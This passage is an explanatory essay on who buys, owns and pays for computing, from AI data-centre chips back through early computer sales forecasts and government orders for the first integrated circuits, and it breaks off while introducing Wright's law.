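# Who drives demand for advanced computing, and what that means for technology forecasts

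## Buyers, owners and users of computing

Demand for computing is the amount of hardware, or time on somebody else's hardware, that people and organisations will pay for. The buyers have changed several times since the 1940s. ENIAC, an American electronic computer of 1946, mostly calculated range tables for artillery. When Thompson and Spanuth wrote *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), more than two billion personal computers were in use. In 2026 the biggest orders come from companies that fill data centres with chips for artificial intelligence (AI).

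Any forecast of how much computing power will exist in ten or thirty years depends on an assumption about who will pay for it, which forecasters often leave unstated. The assumption matters because buyers determine how many chips are made, and also influence which chips companies design and how much computing a dollar buys later.

### Processors, memory and price

A processor is the chip that carries out a computer's arithmetic and logic. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer can run almost any program reasonably well. The graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for drawing video games. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison of typical chips, the GPU runs at about a third of the CPU's clock rate but does roughly a hundred times as many calculations in each clock cycle. This suits work that splits into many similar pieces, such as colouring the pixels of a game or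 multiplying the big tables of numbers inside an AI model. Today's AI chips are either descendants of the GPU or chips designed specially for this multiplication, like Google's TPU.

DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, holds the data a processor is using. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked right beside the processor so that data arrives quickly. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, reports that HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Three companies make most HBM and also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, so orders for AI chips can raise the price of phones.

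Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. Buyers care instead about price-performance, the number of operations or bits of memory that one dollar buys.

Chips can deliver more performance per dollar even as their prices rise. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, launched its P100 in 2016 at $5,700 and its H100 in 2022 at $34,000. The H100 cost six times as much, but by Epoch AI's figures it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI also found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers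 switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

The rate also depends heavily on what one measures. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits trends to chips released since 2007. Arithmetic performance per dollar, at the 16-bit precision common in AI, grew by about 41% a year, while memory capacity per dollar grew by only about 9%. At those rates, after ten years a dollar would buy about thirty times as much arithmetic but less than two and a half times as much memory. A forecast of "computing per dollar" that doesn't specify which it means could be badly wrong for a project that needs both.

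### Who buys, operates, uses and pays

"Demand" covers four roles: buying a chip, operating it, using the result and paying for it in the end. One person usually fills all four for a home gaming computer, but the roles are split among different people and companies for a chatbot.

Someone who asks ChatGPT a question is the end user, the person who finally uses the computation, regardless of who owns the machine it runs on. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot, is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. It owns very little of the hardware involved. It rents chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. These cloud companies operate the machines, and they or their suppliers bought the chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's immediate customer may be a firm that assembles servers and resells them. Outside investors may also own part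 of the data centre.

*AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) credits OpenAI with the capacity it rents. The latter also reports that OpenAI serves around one billion people. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will either miss OpenAI almost entirely or count the same chips twice. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection from 2025, avoids this by modelling owners and end users separately, though its "end users" are AI companies rather than the people who use their services.

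The buyer is the hardest role to pin down. Some ChatGPT users pay for it, but OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026), so investors were paying too. They will have to keep paying if the company's plans hold. A July 2026 presentation to investors showed $856 billion of spending on computing and a projected cash burn of $278 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). The source of the money matters to forecasters because customers keep subscribing as long as they find the product worth its price, whereas investors can stop investing when their expectations change, even if the product is as useful as before.

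Social media divides the roles differently again. Meta runs large AI models to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. It buys and operates most of the chips that run these models, advertisers pay, and the people scrolling are the end users.

An institutional buyer is a government, company or laboratory that buys computing in large orders. An individual user buys or uses computing for personal ends; this includes hobbyists and volunteers who write open-source software. Hundreds of millions of individuals use ChatGPT, but only a handful of institutions buy the computing behind it. Whether individuals or institutions drive demand therefore depends on which role is meant.

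### Why the main buyer depends on the measure

People and offices buying ordinary computers are the main buyers of graphics processors by number of units. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, put shipments of graphics processors for personal computers at 75.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Most are modest, since the count includes graphics circuits built into other processors. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped only about 20 million of them in total by late 2025.

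By contrast, data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Everything else the company sells brought in about $8.2 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

A third measure is computing capacity, usually counted in H100-equivalents. To calculate it, analysts divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that by this measure five hyperscalers, or very large data-centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on chip specifications, and real workloads often run slower than those specifications allow.

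Shares of revenue and shares of capacity may not agree even roughly, because some buyers get more capacity for their money than others. Google designs its own TPUs and pays its manufacturing partners' price for them, while most other buyers pay Nvidia's much larger margin. In Epoch AI's price data for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. (An outside customer would not have got Google's price, so the ratio overstates the TPU's advantage as a product.) Google's share of the world's computing can therefore be much larger than its share of the world's spending. Growth in units can also differ from growth in capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their combined capacity doubled, because the newer chips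 were more powerful.

These shares don't show which buyers' orders change prices. Prices move when orders change faster than supply can adjust, so a fairly small buyer can move them by growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, less than Google alone owned. Yet the article names the two as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices in early 2026, because they were expanding their capacity faster than the industry as a whole. This explanation is consistent with ordinary economics, but it is an informed guess, since nobody has measured the causes.

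Influence over design depends on how many chips buyers want, because designing a specialised chip costs tens of millions of dollars before the first one exists, and that cost has to be spread over enough copies. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many are needed by comparing a specialised chip, which stays as it is, with a series of ordinary CPUs, which keep improving. When CPUs improved by 48% a year, as they did at the peak of Moore's law, a specialised chip twice as fast as a CPU paid off only if buyers wanted about a million of them, because CPUs caught up so soon. When CPUs improved by 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the threshold fell to about 81,000. For a chip a hundred times faster than a CPU, the same slowdown lowered the threshold from 83,000 to 15,000.

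One large company can place an order of that size. Thousands of small users might together want just as many chips but never get their own design, because they have no practical way to combine their orders. A cloud company can combine their demand by paying for the chip and renting it out.

Nvidia's chip designs have shifted toward the customers who spend the most. Scientists who simulate weather or molecules often need 64-bit arithmetic, which is more exact but slower, while AI works well with 16 bits or fewer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit performance in Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, even as the low-precision performance that AI developers want kept growing.

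### Budget times operations per dollar

A single identity connects buyers to forecasts:

computing available to a project = its budget × operations per dollar

It is true by definition, and it helps separate two things that a forecaster can get wrong. As a made-up example, suppose a research project has $10 million and each dollar buys a billion operations, so the project can afford 10¹⁶ operations. A forecaster expects chips to become a hundred times more cost-effective in ten years and assumes the budget will stay fixed.

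| | Budget | Operations per dollar | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10 million | 1 billion | 10¹⁶ |
| Forecast for ten years ahead | $10 million | 100 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| Chips as forecast, richer buyer | $1 billion | 100 billion | 10²⁰ |
| Budget as forecast, slower chips | $10 million | 10 billion | 10¹⁷ |
| Richer buyer and slower chips | $100 million | 10 billion | 10¹⁸ |

If a buyer spends $1 billion, the forecast is too low by a factor of a hundred, even though its assumptions about chips are exactly right. That buyer need not wait for better chips, because $1 billion buys 10¹⁸ operations today, ten years earlier than forecast. In the last row, both factors are wrong by a factor of ten, but the errors cancel and the total is right. This makes the method look sound, but anyone who trusts it for the following decade is relying on the errors happening to cancel again.

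In recent years, computing budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about ninety times as much, according to Epoch AI. A 49% annual improvement in price-performance compounds to a little over threefold in three years.

That comparison is rough because it applies an owner's price to a renter's budget, which overstates how much computing the budget buys. Epoch AI's 49% is based on what a chip costs its owner. Anthropic mostly rents, and its rent also covers servers, buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit. Rents can even rise while new chips become more cost-effective, as happened in early 2026.

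When its terms refer to the same parties, the identity provides a quick check on a forecast. Epoch AI used it this way in May 2026, when hyperscalers were raising capital spending by about 70% a year and AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives computing growth of about 2.2 times a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's proposed range of two to three times. Using the newer figure of 49% for the annual improvement in cost-effectiveness would give about 2.5.

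### Two views of what sets the pace

The identity doesn't explain what makes either factor grow, and opinions differ on this. On one view, institutions with large budgets set the pace. They can raise the first factor simply by deciding to, since a government or company that wants a result badly enough will buy it years before anyone else could afford it. They can also influence the second, because their orders are large enough to justify designing a new chip and, on some accounts, to lower the cost of making it. Nvidia's revenue and the rental prices of 2026 fit this view well. On this view, forecasters should study the plans and finances of a few dozen organisations.

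The other view is that demand is driven mainly by mass markets of individuals and open developers, the programmers who publish their work for anyone to use and improve. For hardware, Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which early customers' purchases fund a better version of a product, which then attracts more customers. Over decades of this cycle, the processor grew from a few military and space applications into a market of billions, large enough to support the $183 billion Intel spent on research and factories in ten years. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster after 1971. Similarly, people who played games paid for the GPU's early development before AI researchers rewrote their programs to run on it. Open developers add to demand by giving people new reasons to buy a machine. A forecaster who holds this view would watch sales of ordinary devices, and what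 people do with them, more closely than any laboratory's budget.

Thompson and Spanuth thought the cycle was weakening by 2021. As CPUs improved more slowly, people replaced their computers less often, and users with enough money and suitable work were leaving for specialised chips. If they are right, the mass-market view could be a poor account of computing in 2026, even if it was a good one in 1985.

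Chatbots show why it is hard to settle from present-day figures whether mass markets or institutions drive demand for advanced computing. A billion people ask chatbots questions, but a few companies ordered the chips, largely with investors' money and ahead of the revenue. Who bought a kind of chip first is better evidence. It favours institutions if governments or laboratories bought the chip while it was still too expensive for anyone else and its price fell afterwards, and the mass market if individuals were already buying it by the million when laboratories took it up.

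## Predicting the market for the first computers, 1943 to 1960

Only institutions could afford the first electronic computers. Remington Rand, an American maker of office machines, charged $1,125,000 for its first UNIVAC in 1951, according to TIME's *The Brain Builders*, a profile of IBM from the mid-1950s. Predicting sales meant guessing how many institutions did enough arithmetic to need one. Most guesses were far too low, though the most famous one is probably apocryphal.

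### The "five computers" line

Books and websites usually credit Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, with saying in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." IBM then made its money from punched-card machines, which businesses and governments used to sort and add up records. Watson's biographer Kevin Maney searched for the line's origin but did not find it in any speech, document or press article from the time. The IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Thomas J. Watson, Sr*, calls the quotation "probably apocryphal".

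Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, could trace the "world market" wording back only to a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions and suspects in *Our Daily Bleg* that the line is a later invention. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had printed a related story in 1965, in which Watson estimated in the early 1950s that the American economy could use at most five machines. Shapiro's version attributes the line to Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., instead.

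IBM says people misunderstood something Watson Jr. told its stockholders on 28 April 1953. He was talking about one model, the IBM 701. The company had taken a design on paper to "some 20 concerns" that might use it, expecting orders for five machines, and "came home with orders for 18". If IBM is right, later writers turned the expected result of one sales trip into a forecast for the whole world and moved it back ten years. The explanation is plausible, since the number and the surname match, but it doesn't account for the *Spiegel* story about the father.

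The computer engineer Gordon Bell pointed out that a 1943 forecast of a market for five computers would have held for about ten years.

Watson Sr. did misjudge computers. Watson Jr. wrote in his memoirs, quoted in History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, that his father thought punched-card machines and giant computers "belonged in totally separate realms". IBM had roughly 90% of the punched-card business at the time. Its customers already processed large volumes of payrolls, bills and insurance records by machine, so they were the biggest future market for computers, but Watson Sr. did not see them that way.

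### Orders for the IBM 701

The 701 began as a military project called the Defense Calculator. When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Watson Sr. asked the country's political leaders how IBM could help. According to IBM, they wanted a computer that could finish long calculations, like those behind many military operations, in minutes. IBM's planner James Birkenstock and scientist Cuthbert Hurd studied the needs in Washington and told Watson Jr. that they could find customers for thirty machines.

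IBM eventually built nineteen of the machines, according to *The machine that built IBM* (2026), so the estimate of thirty was about 1.6 times too high. The expectation of five orders was 3.6 times too low, since IBM got eighteen. The two forecasts are compatible because thirty was a total and five was the number of orders IBM hoped to get from one trip. Both five and eighteen should be treated as approximate. Watson Jr. later remembered the first inquiries as producing 11 firm customers and 10 likely ones, and an executive describing a success to stockholders has some reason to understate the original hopes.

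By early 1952, production costs had risen so much that IBM doubled the planned rent. Customers stayed, to the "total amazement" of Watson Jr., who quoted stockholders a rent of between $12,000 and $18,000 a month the following year. IBM had evidently underestimated how much its customers would pay.

### One machine, or three, for all of Britain

In Britain the low estimates came from scientists who were closely involved with computers. Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, ran the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) at Teddington, where the mathematician Alan Turing was designing the ACE computer. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, report that Turing's employers expected this one machine to meet the computing needs of "the whole country". Darwin wrote in 1946 that this was "very possible".

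Darwin also acted on that belief. In February 1946 the mathematician Max Newman applied to the Royal Society for money to build a computer at Manchester, and the Society asked Darwin and Douglas Hartree for advice. Hartree was a physicist who had built mechanical calculating machines and would soon write a program for ENIAC. According to the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2009), Darwin opposed the grant because he thought the ACE would be enough, but Hartree supported it and won the argument.

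Hartree's estimate, a few years later, was only slightly higher than Darwin's. Lord Bowden, who joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950, recalled asking for Hartree's opinion in a 1969 lecture (transcribed in Landau 2008, *Three digital computers*). Hartree told him that three machines, at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. In a fuller version of the lecture, Bowden quoted Hartree as adding that nobody else would need a computer or be able to afford one. *Douglas Hartree*, from the LEO Computers Society, dates a similar remark to 1950 and includes a possible fourth machine in Scotland.

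These are recollections, and Bowden's is partly inaccurate. He placed the conversation around 1951 and described the three machines as still under construction, but the Cambridge machine had been running since May 1949 and a pilot version of the ACE since May 1950. The substance is still fairly reliable, because Bowden heard Hartree's view directly and said that Hartree told the story at his own expense for the rest of his life.

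Britain had fewer than 16 production computers in use by the end of 1955 (Lavington 2012, *The Atlas story*). Hartree's estimate was therefore about five times too low within five years, and Darwin's about fifteen times too low within ten. Both were probably further off than this, because the count leaves out one-off machines like Cambridge's. Hartree's error has kept growing, because his estimate covered all the calculations that would "ever" be needed.

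Well-informed people made these estimates, which look almost sensible given the figures in the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*. A person with a desk calculating machine could multiply about 500 pairs of ten-digit numbers in a working day, and the Ferranti computer could do about the same amount of work in two seconds. Over an eight-hour day, one computer could therefore replace 14,400 people, and three could replace 43,200. In practice early computers were slower, because they could spend nine-tenths of their time reading cards and printing results. Even at a tenth of the full speed, three machines would do the work of more than 4,000 people at desks.

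The calculation behind such an estimate, whether or not anyone wrote it down, is

machines needed = existing calculation work ÷ work one machine can do

If a forecast divides the existing volume of calculation by the speed of one computer, the predicted market shrinks as computers get faster. A computer a thousand times faster would have a thousandth as many predicted buyers. The forecast is right only if people keep doing the same calculations after calculating becomes far cheaper.

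Hartree expected computers to be used for new kinds of problems. In a 1946 newspaper interview, he said that the implications of the ACE were too vast to conceive. In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, quoted in the biographical article *Douglas Hartree*, he mentioned economic, medical and sociological problems that nobody could study yet because they required too much computing. He apparently believed that three machines could handle these too.

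Hartree seems to have missed the demand from office work, although there was an example close at hand. J. Lyons, a catering company, had given £2,500 towards the Cambridge computer and then built its own version, called LEO. *Early British Computers* records that LEO was running test programs by the spring of 1951 and doing regular clerical jobs for the company by November. Lyons was therefore finishing a fourth computer at about the time Hartree told Bowden that three would be enough.

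### What Howard Aiken said

Howard Aiken, the Harvard computer designer whose first large calculator IBM helped to build, supposedly made a similar prediction in 1947, saying that six electronic computers would be enough for the whole United States. History-Computer's *Howard Aiken* repeats the quotation but adds that his biographers cannot confirm it.

In *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, the historian I. Bernard Cohen (1998) concluded from the documents that Aiken did once say one or two computers would be enough, but only for a special kind of use, not for everything the country might want to compute. It therefore makes no sense to judge his remark against total sales.

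Low estimates of the whole American market did exist. Aiken recalled in 1952 that people had originally thought half a dozen large computers in research laboratories would meet the country's needs. *Business Week* reported in 1963 that the prevailing estimate in 1950 had been eight or ten. According to TIME (2015), the United States had about 100 computers in the early 1950s and 22,500 by 1965. An estimate of ten was therefore about ten times too low within a few years and more than 2,000 times too low after fifteen. The second comparison is somewhat unfair, because people in 1950 were thinking of giant machines and the later total includes small ones.

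Opinion soon changed. For a 2004 study described in the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read the predictions published from the mid-1940s to 1964. They concluded that experts failed to foresee the importance of computers only before 1950. Expectations then rose so high through the 1950s that they would have looked foolish without a similar rise in sales, which did occur.

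### IBM's forecast for the 650

The optimism in print did not necessarily reach the people planning production. In July 1953 IBM announced the 650, a smaller computer for customers who used punched cards and did not want to move straight to a giant machine. The Computer History Museum's *IBM 650 System* gives an original forecast of 50 machines and production of nearly 2,000, about 40 times IBM's forecast. *The IBM 650 "Magnetic Drum Data Processing Machine"* and Guinness World Records' *First electronic computer to ship 1,000 units* give the same two figures. All three may rely on IBM's own later account, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

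IBM corrected most of the error in its forecast for the 650 after half a year of actual orders. It delivered the first machine to an insurance company in Boston in December 1954. By the middle of 1955 more than 75 were running, and IBM expected to deliver more than 700 others over the next few years. A year later it had 300 installed and was making one a day. When production ended in 1962, the revised forecast had proved too low by a factor of about 2.5.

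| Prediction | Result | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, 1946: one machine, the ACE, for Britain | About 15 production machines by the end of 1955 | About 15 times too low |
| Hartree, about 1951: three machines for Britain, for good | About 15 production machines by the end of 1955 | About 5 times too low, and growing |
| Birkenstock and Hurd, about 1950: 30 customers for the 701 | 19 built | 1.6 times too high |
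| IBM, early 1950s: five orders for the 701 from some 20 firms | 18 orders | 3.6 times too low |
| IBM, about 1953: 50 sales of the 650 | Nearly 2,000 made by 1962 | About 40 times too low |
| IBM, mid-1955: at least 775 of the 650 in all | Nearly 2,000 made by 1962 | Up to 2.6 times too low |

### Errors about buyers, uses and prices

Hartree and Darwin were wrong mainly about what computers would be used for. They thought of a computer as a replacement for people doing scientific calculations, and a country does only a limited number of those. Hartree, at least, also assumed that computers would stay expensive, since he said that nobody else would ever be able to afford one.

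The 701's customers, by contrast, wanted it for roughly the defence and scientific work that IBM had in mind, and they paid double the planned rent. IBM had underestimated how much they wanted it. Unexpected uses appeared later, including a demonstration of machine translation, an early machine-learning program and weather prediction, but they cannot explain the 18 orders, because customers placed those when the machine existed only on paper.

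IBM set the price of the 650 itself but misjudged how many businesses would want a computer at that price. A 650 rented for less than $4,000 a month, about a quarter of the rent of a 701, and IBM made about a hundred times as many. The lower rent probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the 650 was also easier to adopt for offices that already ran on punched cards. Still, the two machines suggest an unusual pattern of demand. A few institutions would pay almost anything for a computer, and none of them dropped out when the rent doubled. Well over a thousand other potential customers would rent one only if it was cheap and suited their existing work. IBM could learn a lot about the first group by visiting 20 firms, but almost nothing about the second.

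By the mid-1950s IBM was now measuring the market by the amount of existing clerical work, which was far larger than the amount of scientific calculation. *The Brain Builders* reports that machines then did only 5% of office work and that IBM saw no reason why they could not do more than 35%. IBM by then held orders for 129 large computers, in addition to the 650s.

Some of the caution was reasonable. Britain rationed petrol until 1950 and food until 1954, and *Early British Computers* considers it very unlikely that industry could have exploited a computer straight away even if the national machine had been ready in 1948. IBM had a further reason to guess low, because it usually rented its computers out and had to pay to build them first. The 129 large machines would cost more than $1 million each to build and together bring in nearly $50 million a year, so IBM would need over two and a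 half years of rent to recover the construction cost. The risk of spending money on too many machines was a good reason for a small first production run, since IBM could build more later, but it was not much evidence of how many customers there were. Darwin had less excuse, because he used his low estimate to argue against letting anyone else build a computer.

The buyers these forecasters overlooked were still institutions. Insurance companies and caterers began buying computers alongside laboratories and defence contractors, but even the 650 cost $150,000 to buy, far more than an individual user could afford. A forecaster who assumed in 1950 that only institutions would buy computers would have been right for the whole decade, but could still have underestimated sales by a factor of a thousand.

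## Government orders for the first integrated circuits, and whether large orders make chips cheaper

An integrated circuit, or chip, is one piece of semiconductor that holds several transistors (electronic switches) and the connections between them. Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, demonstrated the first one in 1958. In the early 1960s the American government bought nearly all the chips sold. Prices fell, and private customers then bought most of the chips.

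The sequence of events for chips is clear enough, but it is much harder to establish whether government orders made chips cheap or whether they were getting cheaper anyway. Supporters of industrial policy often argue that a government can order so much of almost any new product that ordinary customers can soon afford it.

### Government purchases, 1955 to 1979

Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a history of the American government's part in the chip industry, gives these sales of integrated circuits in millions of dollars:

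| Year | All sales | To the government | Government share | To everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

"Government" here means mainly the armed forces and NASA, and the figures include chips inside equipment that contractors built for them. The government's purchases for the first three years are estimates, so the 100% for 1962 may well mean "nearly all". By 1968 the government was buying nearly thirty times as much as in 1962, but its share had fallen by almost two-thirds because other customers' purchases had grown faster.

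The government could account for all of this market in 1962 because the market was tiny. American firms sold $575 million of semiconductor devices that year, mostly separate transistors and similar parts. Integrated circuits made up less than 1% of those sales and less than 2% of the government's semiconductor spending. The government never accounted for most semiconductor sales between 1955 and 1977. Its share peaked at 48% in 1960, when it spent $258 million, and had fallen to 6% by 1973, when it spent $201 million.

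Slomovic also reports who used the semiconductors in the end:

| Use | 1960 | 1965 | 1968 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and aerospace | 50% | 36% | 35% | 10% |
| Computers | 30% | 24% | 35% | 30% |
| Consumer products | 5% | 14% | 10% | 28% |

Industrial equipment took the rest. Consumer products included calculators, watches and cars, so individuals were paying for a growing share of the world's chips before many of them owned a computer. The percentages come from several market-research sources and exclude chips that companies made for their own use. IBM alone made nearly 15% of America's integrated circuits for its own use, and counting such production might raise computers' share to 40%.

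### Apollo, Minuteman II and IBM

NASA needed a computer small and light enough to fly to the Moon. Eldon Hall, who led its design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried chips from two companies. EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon*, which draws on Hall's writings, gives the prices. The Navy, for which Hall's laboratory had designed a missile computer, authorised an order for 64 simple logic circuits from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each. Texas Instruments made them by hand and didn't deliver them until late 1962. In February 1962 the laboratory ordered 100 circuits from a rival, Fairchild Semiconductor, at $43.50 each, and they arrived within days. In April it ordered 200 more at $29.10 each.

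Fairchild could charge a twenty-third of its rival's price because its planar process built many identical circuits at once, in flat layers on a silicon wafer. The size of the order can't explain the gap, since orders of 64 and 100 chips are both tiny. Fairchild's price then fell by a third between February and April, perhaps just because the later order was bigger. This drop looks more like a learning effect than the first gap does, but Fairchild could hardly have learned much from making 100 chips for MIT.

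The large orders came afterwards. Hall designed the computer around a single type of circuit so that NASA would buy as many copies of it as possible, which he hoped would improve quality and lower the cost. NASA approved the use of chips in December 1962. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the programme used 200,000 circuits, at $20 to $30 each. EEJournal reports that it also used more than 800,000 of a newer double circuit for a later version of the computer, and that at one point it was using 40% of America's output of chips. That share is plausible for a short period, because 200,000 circuits at those prices cost $4 million to $6 million, and all American chip sales in 1962 and 1963 came to $20 million.

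Yet $20 to $30 is hardly less than the $29.10 MIT paid when it ordered 200. The price may have fallen within that range over the several years of purchases, but by these figures the biggest price drops came before the biggest orders.

The Air Force made the other large commitment when it chose chips for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract in autumn 1962 to design more than a dozen custom circuits for it. According to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of chips by 1965.

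These buyers cared more about weight and reliability than about price. A 1952 study found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of problems with vacuum tubes, the fragile glass devices that transistors replaced. In the mid-to-late 1950s, the armed forces paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did. Brock, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, calls the military a "price-insensitive customer", a phrase that would also describe the IBM 701's first customers.

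The military was willing to pay more for silicon transistors because they worked over a wider range of temperatures than germanium ones. In 1954 a silicon transistor from Texas Instruments cost $23.95 and a germanium one cost $3.56, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Texas Instruments reached its goal of a $2.50 silicon transistor in 1963, and three years later the industry was making more silicon devices than germanium ones.

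IBM, on the other hand, decided not to use integrated circuits in the System/360, the family of computers on which it would stake much of its business. In 1960 IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker. Its decision was reasonable, because the first chips were fairly slow, replaced only a handful of components each and cost many times as much as the separate transistors that could do the same job. Scientific Data Systems, a new company, brought out a computer with integrated circuits in 1964, while IBM did not ship one until 1969.

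A large budget was therefore not enough to make an institution buy integrated circuits early. IBM could build good computers from older parts because its customers kept the machines in offices. NASA needed integrated circuits because it had no other design that met its limits on weight, size and power.

Government orders probably helped the industry in several ways besides volume. Slomovic, following the economist Richard Levin, points out that high prices for the first units encouraged companies to invest in production, and that government payments made as work progressed reduced their risk. Military engineers also told manufacturers in detail what was going wrong. The government wanted at least two suppliers for each part, so companies had to share their know-how. Fairchild lost interest in the Apollo circuits within a few years, and a second supplier, Philco, made most of them.

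### Inventions made without military orders

The government bought the first chips, but it hadn't paid anyone to invent them. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better switches and amplifiers for telephone lines. Its managers worried that the military would classify the device and keep it for weapons, so they told the military only a week before telling the public. Slomovic reports that several historians found no evidence that military demand played a significant part in the invention. AT&T was itself an enormous user of electronics, so the case still fits the view that large institutions determine how fast technology advances.

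The armed forces tried to invent something like the integrated circuit. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on a scheme for packing components into small modules, the Navy worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force had a programme for what it called "molecular electronics". None of these led to the chip. Kilby worked without government money at Texas Instruments, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild saw how to manufacture integrated circuits with the planar process. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract after Kilby showed that the idea worked. A 1977 MIT study concluded that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations had come directly from military-funded projects.

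The prospect of orders may still have mattered. Kilby knew that the military wanted smaller electronics, and Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind for the invention. A company may pay for its own research if it is confident that somebody will buy the result at almost any price.

Opinions differ on how much later chips would have arrived without the government. Slomovic suggests that it brought the industry forward by a few years at best, while an EEJournal article suggests that the delay might have been as long as a decade. Neither estimate is based on a measurement. The difference matters to a forecaster because, at Moore's original rate of one doubling a year, a three-year delay would leave chips with an eighth as many components, and a ten-year delay with about a thousandth as many.

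### How the Pentagon lost its influence over chip design

By the 1970s commercial buyers were more attractive customers for chipmakers than the Pentagon. The military wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation and pass its own strict reliability tests. It also expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon was in service, while commercial products lasted only a few years. Companies had accepted these conditions when the military was half of their market, but after its share fell to a tenth, many preferred to design chips for other customers, and the electronics in weapons fell behind what ordinary companies could buy.

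In 1979 the Department of Defense started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme (VHSIC), which paid contractors to develop advanced chips for weapons. Its cost rose from about $200 million at the start to nearly $1 billion by 1988. Over nine years, $1 billion averages about $110 million a year, or 2% to 3% of American semiconductor makers' sales in 1977.

The programme did well technically. Its first phase aimed for a fivefold improvement over the best chips then in any laboratory, and the six contractors achieved it, though most finished some months late. The smallest features on these chips were 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across. A second phase began in 1984 and aimed for 0.5 microns, and IBM announced a working 0.5-micron chip in May 1988.

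Very few of the chips went into weapons. When Slomovic was writing in 1988, the F-111D bomber was the only system receiving them. The contractors blamed managers of weapons programmes who didn't want to risk untried technology, especially when it cost more than older chips. A quarter of a century earlier, the Air Force had taken this kind of risk with Minuteman II.

The Pentagon also restricted commercial use of the results because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy them. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited possible restrictions as a reason for staying out of the program. Some manufacturers complained that without commercial sales they could not make enough chips to bring the price down. Meanwhile Intel was about to launch the 80486, a processor it had developed for the commercial market. It had more than a million transistors and 1-micron features, finer than those of VHSIC's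 first phase. Government laboratories later built supercomputers from chips designed for consumers.

VHSIC may have been worth the money for military reasons, and Slomovic thought it probably gave American weapons a lead of several years over Soviet ones. But the program gave the Pentagon little of the influence it had in the early 1960s, when the Pentagon spent far less on chips and was almost the only customer.

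### Wright's law

The usual argument that large orders make a product cheaper relies on Wright's law, also known as the learning curve. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane fell in a regular way as the factory built more of them. In symbols,

C = C₁ × Z⁻ᵇ

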